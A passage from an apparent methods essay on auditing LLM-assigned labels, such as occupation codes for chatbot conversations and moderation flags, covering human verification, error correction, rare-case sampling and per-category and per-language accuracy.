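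Models agreed much more closely under a different rubric. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored the O*NET tasks by how feasible it would be for AI to learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Gemini 3.8 Flash's occupation scores correlated at 0.97 with those from both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The better agreement could come from the newer models, a clearer rubric or both. GLM-5.3 still gave higher scores than Gemini on average (33.1 compared with 29.0), so the number of occupations above a fixed threshold could differ between the two.

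The corrections in this section cannot show which exposure scores are right, because there are no true codes to check them against. According to Northwestern University's account, "exposure" can mean that AI could do part of a task, that it would make workers more productive, or that jobs will disappear. Researchers would have to choose one of these meanings and have experts score a sample of tasks by it before they could estimate any model's error. Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report results from several models, which shows how much the choice of model matters but not which result is correct.

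### What a correction can't recover

All these methods correct totals, averages or regression coefficients, not individual labels. An agency may know that about 300 of the 3,380 texts coded B belong to C, but not which ones. The corrected total therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants to interview everyone in C. A corrected value such as 10 also gives no information about any single text.

A correction is also only as accurate as the human codes it uses. If reviewers who can see Classifier 1's labels catch only half of its errors, the corrected share for C will be 7.5% instead of 9%.

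A national correction may not work for smaller groups. In the earlier example with two regions, Classifier 2 counted too few people in D in the North and too many in the South, but got the national total right. A correction estimated for the whole country is therefore zero and doesn't fix either regional error. Inverting the matrix separately for each region would give the right counts, but only because the example assumes the same error rates in both. Without that assumption, the agency needs human-coded cases from each region.

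A random sample may leave out very small groups entirely. Suppose a file of 10,000 workers includes only one in a given occupation, and the classifier always misses that occupation. A random sample of 500 will leave that worker out 95% of the time, and the corrected total will be zero. The other 5% of the time, the corrected total will be 20, because each sampled worker stands for 20 in the file. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates average out to the true total over many samples, but the agency has only one sample. If a group has no chance of selection, for instance because the annotators read only English and the team left out all texts in other languages, the estimate isn't right even on average.

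## How would these checks work for LLM labels outside official statistics?

The work closest to occupation coding outside government is research on how people use AI. Several companies have used LLMs to match large samples of chatbot conversations to tasks or activities in the O*NET job database, to see which occupations AI is relevant to. According to *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun using the study's scores in its categories of AI exposure.

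### What the AI usage studies checked

Anthropic's first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Claude to match about a million conversations with the chatbot to O*NET tasks. The nearly 20,000 tasks were too many for one prompt, so Claude picked one of 12 broad groups, then a subgroup, then a task. Human raters checked 150 conversations and found the assignment acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the broadest level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for the task itself.

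This is dependent verification, since the raters judged labels that Claude had already assigned. If they caught half of the errors, as Statistics Sweden assumed of its verifiers, the error rate for tasks would be 28% instead of 14%. Asking whether a label is acceptable makes some sense here, because many O*NET tasks overlap and several may fit.

The study doesn't report accuracy for any single category, and it could hardly have measured this with 150 conversations. Nearly half of all conversations were in the information technology group, and less than 5% were in healthcare. If the checked conversations had the same mix, at most about seven were about healthcare. The raters rejected seven labels at the broadest level, so Claude could have mislabeled every healthcare conversation and still scored 95.3%.

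*How are AI agents used?* (2026) used a similar method with a blind check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call into the same kind of hierarchy, and 14 people with graduate degrees labeled samples without seeing its labels. They agreed with Claude on the broad group for 74% of tools and for 78% of servers, which are bundles of tools. Tools differ from conversations, so the blind check may not explain the whole gap from 95.3%.

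For servers, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.32. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, presumably because most servers belong to one group, information technology. The researchers considered the narrower levels less reliable and reported results only for broad groups.

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft did check their labels blind. They had GPT-4o read 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot and decide which of 332 work activities matched the user's goal and which matched what the AI did. Three of the researchers independently labeled 195 conversations, using 95 to improve the prompts and keeping 100 for the final test. On the test, kappa averaged about 0.51 between two annotators and 0.40 between an annotator and GPT-4o.

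Annotators judged 20 candidate activities per conversation, for a total of about 2,000 decisions on user goals, or about six per activity. Raw agreement was well over 90%, mainly because very few activities fit any one conversation, so nearly all the decisions were "no match". Tomlinson and colleagues give no results for single activities.

The study counts an activity as covered by AI if it makes up at least 0.05% of usage. Each conversation is split equally among the activities it matches, which is about three on average for users' goals. If GPT-4o wrongly matched an activity to 150 of 100,000 conversations, the activity would reach the threshold even if nobody used AI for it. A test of 100 conversations can't detect an error that rare.

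*Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use had GPT-5 mini assign each of about a million conversations to the best-fitting O*NET activity. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.27 between the OpenAI study's two human annotators. That one figure covers the whole task, so it can't show whether the annotators agreed more on some activities than on others.

Later studies have added new measures without much new checking. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced measures such as task success and how much autonomy users give Claude. It tested them mainly for "directional accuracy" on a small set of transcripts, and the chapter introducing them gives no accuracy figures. Anthropic also switched the classifying model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, noting that such changes had tended to have modest effects. Its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) calls accurate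 classification of Claude's work a moving target. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Microsoft's method to a workplace assistant and refers readers to the earlier paper for validation, although office workers may write quite different requests from people using a free chatbot.

#### Coding Twitter users

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) studied how people in different occupations reacted to the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-4o mini read the profile descriptions of 1.6 million Twitter users and write down an official US occupation code from memory. It assigned codes to about 494,000 of them. Some codes came from an older version of the list, and the researchers corrected these by hand.

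Two authors checked a random sample of 200 users, of whom 66 had an identifiable occupation. Each judged 59 of the 66 codes reasonable (89.4%), and both accepted 56 (84.8%). The list has 873 occupations, so at least 807 had no test case. The paper reports no results by occupation. It does report an F1 score for each label in a different task, labeling tweets as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT, but that is much easier with three labels and 500 checked tweets.

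The study found that people in occupations that require more writing were less positive about ChatGPT, so its conclusions depend on the occupation codes. If GPT-4o mini tended to code people who mention a blog as writers, whatever their job, the results for "writers" would partly describe bloggers. The 66 cases probably include too few writers to show whether this happened.

### An audit for 20 labels

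Suppose a company uses an LLM to assign each of a million chatbot conversations a year to one of 20 areas of work. A full audit would take most of its methods from the statistical agencies.

The team first fixes the model version, prompt and label definitions, and sets aside every conversation it used while writing the prompt. Then it draws 150 conversations from each label the LLM assigned, 3,000 in all, which is enough to roughly estimate each label's error rate. It draws another 1,000 at random from the whole million.

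The random sample mainly improves the estimates for large labels. If the LLM labeled 150,000 conversations "office administration" and people check 150 of them, each mislabeled conversation they find counts as 1,000 in the estimate. The random sample adds about 150 more from this label, so each one counts as only 500. It also includes conversations the LLM left unlabeled.

The team removes the LLM's labels and shuffles the 4,000 conversations. Without shuffling, a coder who gets 150 legal conversations in a row will soon guess the LLM's label. One person codes each conversation, and a second person independently codes 800 of them, 40 from each label. A third person resolves their disagreements. If the first two often disagree about one label, its definition probably needs revising.

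The table shows how the team would calculate the results for one label, legal work:

| Label from the LLM | Conversations | Checked | Truly legal | Estimated legal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work | 20,000 | 170 | 153 | 18,000 |
| Office administration | 150,000 | 300 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Education | 100,000 | 250 | 5 | 2,000 |
| The other 17 labels | 730,000 | 3,280 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 166 | 24,000 |

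Precision is 153 out of 170, or 90%. To calculate recall, the team has to weight each label's results by the label's size:

$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{N_i\,a_{ii}}{\sum_j N_j\,a_{ij}} = \frac{18{,}000}{24{,}000} = 75\%$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of conversations with label $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of those checked that belong in category $i$. The estimated total for legal work is 24,000, so the LLM's total of 20,000 is a sixth too low. The estimate has a standard error of about 1,700, so the true total is probably between 20,600 and 27,400, and recall between 66% and 87%. The uncertainty is a little larger than this, because the 17 labels where checkers found no legal conversations may still contain a few.

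The final report would have one row for each label, with the LLM's total, the estimated true total and its range, precision, recall, the label that receives most of the misplaced cases, and how often the two people agreed. If researchers plan to compare groups of users, they also need to check error rates within each group.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) shows that most of these checks are feasible. The study gave users of a chatbot platform either a warm, "relational" persona or a neutral one, and an LLM classified what each user wanted. Two research assistants independently labeled 1,600 sessions, 200 for each combination of persona and intent, without knowing the LLM's labels or the persona. A third person helped settle disagreements. Precision ranged from 72.3% to 90.5% across categories, and recall from 77.3% to 91.6%. The error rates for the two personas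 were 16.3% and 16.0%, so misclassification is unlikely to have created the difference between them, although the kinds of mistakes could still differ.

Omitting the weights can greatly change the results. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had an LLM judge whether chatbots completed users' tasks, then drew 300 conversations, split equally among its three labels. The LLM agreed with one annotator on 52% of this sample and with the other on 39%. Weighting by how often the LLM assigned each label in the full dataset raised these estimates to 72% and 81%.

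When the company changes the model or the prompt, it runs the old and new versions on the same million conversations and compares the labels. Suppose 50,000 labels change. Only those conversations can alter the totals, so people can code perhaps 1,000 of them and keep the earlier results for the conversations whose labels stayed the same. If the company rewrites a definition, the old human labels for the affected categories are no longer valid, so people have to recode those conversations too.

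### Finding rare cases

The audit works less well for very rare labels. Suppose 1,000 of a million texts contain threats, and the classifier flags 500 of these and nothing else. Checking 150 flagged texts would show perfect precision. The other 500 threats are spread over 999,500 unflagged texts, about one in 2,000. If people check 3,000 random unflagged texts, they will find an average of 1.5 threats. They will find none 22% of the time, and the team might then conclude that the classifier misses nothing. If they find one, the team would estimate 333 missed threats, and if they find two, 666. To reduce the standard error to 20% of the estimate, they would have to find about 25 missed threats, which means checking about 50,000 unflagged texts.

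In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers used an LLM to find online research tasks in which participants had used AI even though the instructions prohibited it. Their random validation sample contained too few such prohibitions to assess the label, so they reviewed all 73 submissions the LLM had flagged and confirmed 61 (83.6%). They state that they can't estimate recall.

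#### Sampling by score

If the classifier gives each text a score, such as the probability of "threat", people can check more of the texts that were nearly flagged. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged texts with the highest scores contain 400 of the 500 missed threats. If people check 1,000 of these at random, they will find about 40 threats, each representing ten. The estimate is 400 missed threats among the 10,000, with a standard error of about 60.

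People also have to check some of the low-scoring texts, because the estimate otherwise assumes that these contain no threats. If they check 2,000 and find none, as many as 1,500 threats could still remain among the 989,500 low-scoring texts, so recall could be anywhere from 21% to about 56%. Sampling by score gives a good estimate of the near misses, but a classifier that gives very low scores to a certain kind of threat will still look better than it is.

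#### Adding a second classifier

Another way to find missed cases is to run a different classifier, such as another company's model or a list of keywords, and have people check the texts that only it flagged. The team can also use the overlap between the two classifiers to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists count fish in a pond in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one classifier finds $n_1$ true cases, the other finds $n_2$ and both find $m$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

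$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The formula assumes that the two classifiers miss cases independently. Suppose the first finds 500 of the 1,000 threats, the second finds 600, and 400 of these are the same. The formula gives 500 × 600 ÷ 400, or 750 threats, so the first classifier seems to find 67% of the threats when it actually finds 50%. The estimate is too low because both classifiers find the obvious threats and overlook the same subtle ones.

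Different LLMs are likely to share errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges that graded answers to riddles from many language communities shared about two thirds of their errors. A second LLM is still useful for finding cases the first one missed, as long as the team treats the resulting recall as an upper estimate.

### Labels without a manual

Census clerks can look up job titles in their index, but no official index exists for labels such as "harmful", "helpful" or "completed", so two careful people can read the same text and disagree.

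Hicke and Tomlinson labeled the 300 conversations themselves, without seeing the LLM's labels or each other's. They agreed on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. In most of the disagreements, the same person marked the task as completed and the other did not. They tended to split this way when a user wrote only "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. The share of completed tasks would therefore depend on whose labels became the standard. A written rule for conversations without a task would settle many of these cases, or the researchers could add a "no task" label.

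Other labels are too vague for one rule to fix. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people labeled 100 messages to a chatbot as collaborative or directive, with a kappa of 0.51. The LLM's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.20 for generating images to 0.40 for writing outreach messages, so a finding that people collaborate more on one kind of work than on another could come from the classifier. Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation is similar. Raters judged its labels the best fit in 90.7% of 150 conversations, again without a breakdown by label.

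Both people and LLMs agree more about concrete, observable things. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly high agreement among LLM judges on whether a response refused a request for violent content, and weak agreement on whether a response was culturally sensitive. The human raters in *CulturalRiddles* usually agreed on whether an answer was correct, but their kappa for 13 types of error was only 0.31–0.41. The researchers attribute this to their guideline, which didn't make clear, for instance, how to tell a made-up answer from a wrong answer of the right kind. They used the error types only for description.

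A team could break "helpful" into narrower questions, such as whether the response refuses, whether it gives a reason and whether it contains the requested information. The answers may not cover everything people mean by "helpful", but an audit can measure errors on them. The team can also keep its own index of difficult cases, with the decision on each, and put the relevant entries in the prompt.

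Sometimes a classifier follows a different manual from the user's. ShieldGemma, a moderation model, covers four types of harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that it missed most of the harmful texts in a test set with broader categories. Many of these texts were probably outside its policy, so missing them was not a mistake under that policy, but a website that relied on the model would still let them through.

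### Moderation classifiers

Content moderation is one of the few areas in which researchers publish results for each category. In *BELLS-O* (2026), several systems judged 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. The table shows the percentage that each system detected:

| System | Privacy | Sexual content | Cyber | Lowest of 11 | Highest of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 93 | 100 | 99 | 85 | 100 |
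| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93 | 99 | 98 | 81 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 92 | 99 | 75 | 99 |
| omni-moderation | 46 | 68 | 90 | 38 | 95 |

Omni-moderation detected 74% of violations, averaged over the categories. On a platform with 1,000 privacy violations and 1,000 cyber-related ones, it would count about 460 and 900. The other three systems would count the two types almost equally. But their detection rates don't show how many harmless texts they flag, and a strict setting probably flags more of them.

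False alarms matter a lot when harmful texts are rare. With $\pi$ as the share of harmful texts, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that flags scams, bullying and other harms. On English texts, it found 88.6% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one text in 1,000 is harmful, only about 6% of the flagged texts are harmful. By category, recall ranged from 84.9% to 94.1% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 4.3%. Recall within a category varied by up to 3.4 percentage points between runs, so a change of that size after a model update may not reflect a real change in performance.

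A low rate of false alarms isn't enough either. *Safety-Flag* gives the example of a sentence proposing to bar disabled children from public schools. It contains no slur, and the model with few false alarms didn't flag it, while two other models did.

#### Errors by language

LLM graders also agree with humans less in some languages than in others. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges' agreement with human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), LLMs judged whether a model had gone along with requests for misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did worse and less consistently in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study that found notably lower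 agreement for Bengali and Odia.

LLM labels are not always most accurate in English, and the direction of the errors can also vary by language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who graded automatically written code comments. The judges agreed with the experts less often on English comments than on those in other languages, and they tended to grade the English comments lower than the experts did. A difference in average grades between English and other comments would therefore partly reflect how strictly the judges graded each language.

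Checking 20 labels in five languages, with 150 texts for each label in each language, would take 15,000 human annotations. Checking each language across all labels first, and then individual labels only in languages where the LLM does badly, would take fewer.

### Authors who adapt

People who describe their jobs to the Census Bureau have little reason to mislead its autocoder, but scammers and harassers benefit from writing posts that a moderation classifier won't flag. They can also change their wording whenever they notice that their posts are disappearing.

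Inverting an old confusion matrix doesn't work here, because the classifier's recall changes whenever scammers change their scripts. If a new script lowers recall from 90% to 60%, the platform will report a third fewer scams even though scammers are sending as many messages as before.

The *SITO* results give a rough idea of how much subtle wording can help scammers avoid detection. The service detected 93.6% of overt cases and 88.2% of subtle ones. This gap is modest, but nobody had repeatedly rewritten the test cases until they passed, as a determined scammer could.

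Sampling by score also becomes less reliable, because a scammer who evades detection gets a low score. The team needs a random sample of unflagged texts and a source that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as user reports or bank complaints. An annual audit may be enough for job descriptions, but the team needs fresh samples more often here because a scam script may last only a few weeks.

### Objections to auditing

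The 20-label audit requires 4,800 human codes, not counting the third person's decisions. At two minutes each, that is 160 hours, or four weeks of work for one person. This is a lot for a student project but little for a company that publishes yearly figures from a million conversations. A team with less time can audit only the labels that its conclusions depend on. If it makes claims about four labels, it needs to check 150 texts from each, plus a random sample to find texts that should have received one of those labels but didn't.

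For chatbot conversations, privacy may be a bigger obstacle than labor. Handa and colleagues could read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, which they acknowledge probably differ from ordinary ones. Tomlinson and colleagues did the labeling themselves because the data were too sensitive for outside annotators. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to read one conversation, although those who agree may also differ from those who don't.

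A more basic objection is that strong LLMs may be more accurate than the people who check them. In *CulturalRiddles*, LLM judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Most of the occupation studies used LLMs from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. If an LLM is right 95% of the time, a human coder is right 90% of the time, and they never make the same mistake, they will disagree on 14.5% of texts. The LLM's error rate will then look almost three times as high as it is if the human's labels are treated as correct.

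The team can handle disagreements as the Census Bureau did in 2012, when its best clerks recoded cases on which the program and ordinary clerks had disagreed. In the 20-label audit, a disagreement rate of 14.5% would leave 580 texts for an expert, who would see both labels without knowing which came from the LLM. This review shows how often each side is right when they disagree, but it misses texts on which both made the same mistake. Higher average accuracy also doesn't guarantee better totals.

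Finally, some uses need only a ranking. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that their scores are more meaningful for comparing occupations than as absolute numbers. A large lead holds even when many labels are wrong. If IT accounts for half of all conversations and healthcare for under 5%, no plausible pattern of misclassification will reverse their order.

Rankings are less reliable when categories have similar shares. If 6% of conversations are about law and 5% about finance, and the classifier finds 70% of the first and 90% of the second with no false matches, it will report 4.2% and 4.5%, in the wrong order. Rankings also become less stable as categories get narrower. Handa and colleagues assigned single conversations to O*NET tasks, then repeated the analysis with groups of similar conversations. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories,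 but the lowest values were 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for tasks. For the rank order of tasks, the correlation fell as low as 0.22. Claude did the assigning both times, so even the 0.95 correlation shows only that the method is consistent, and the ranking could still be wrong.
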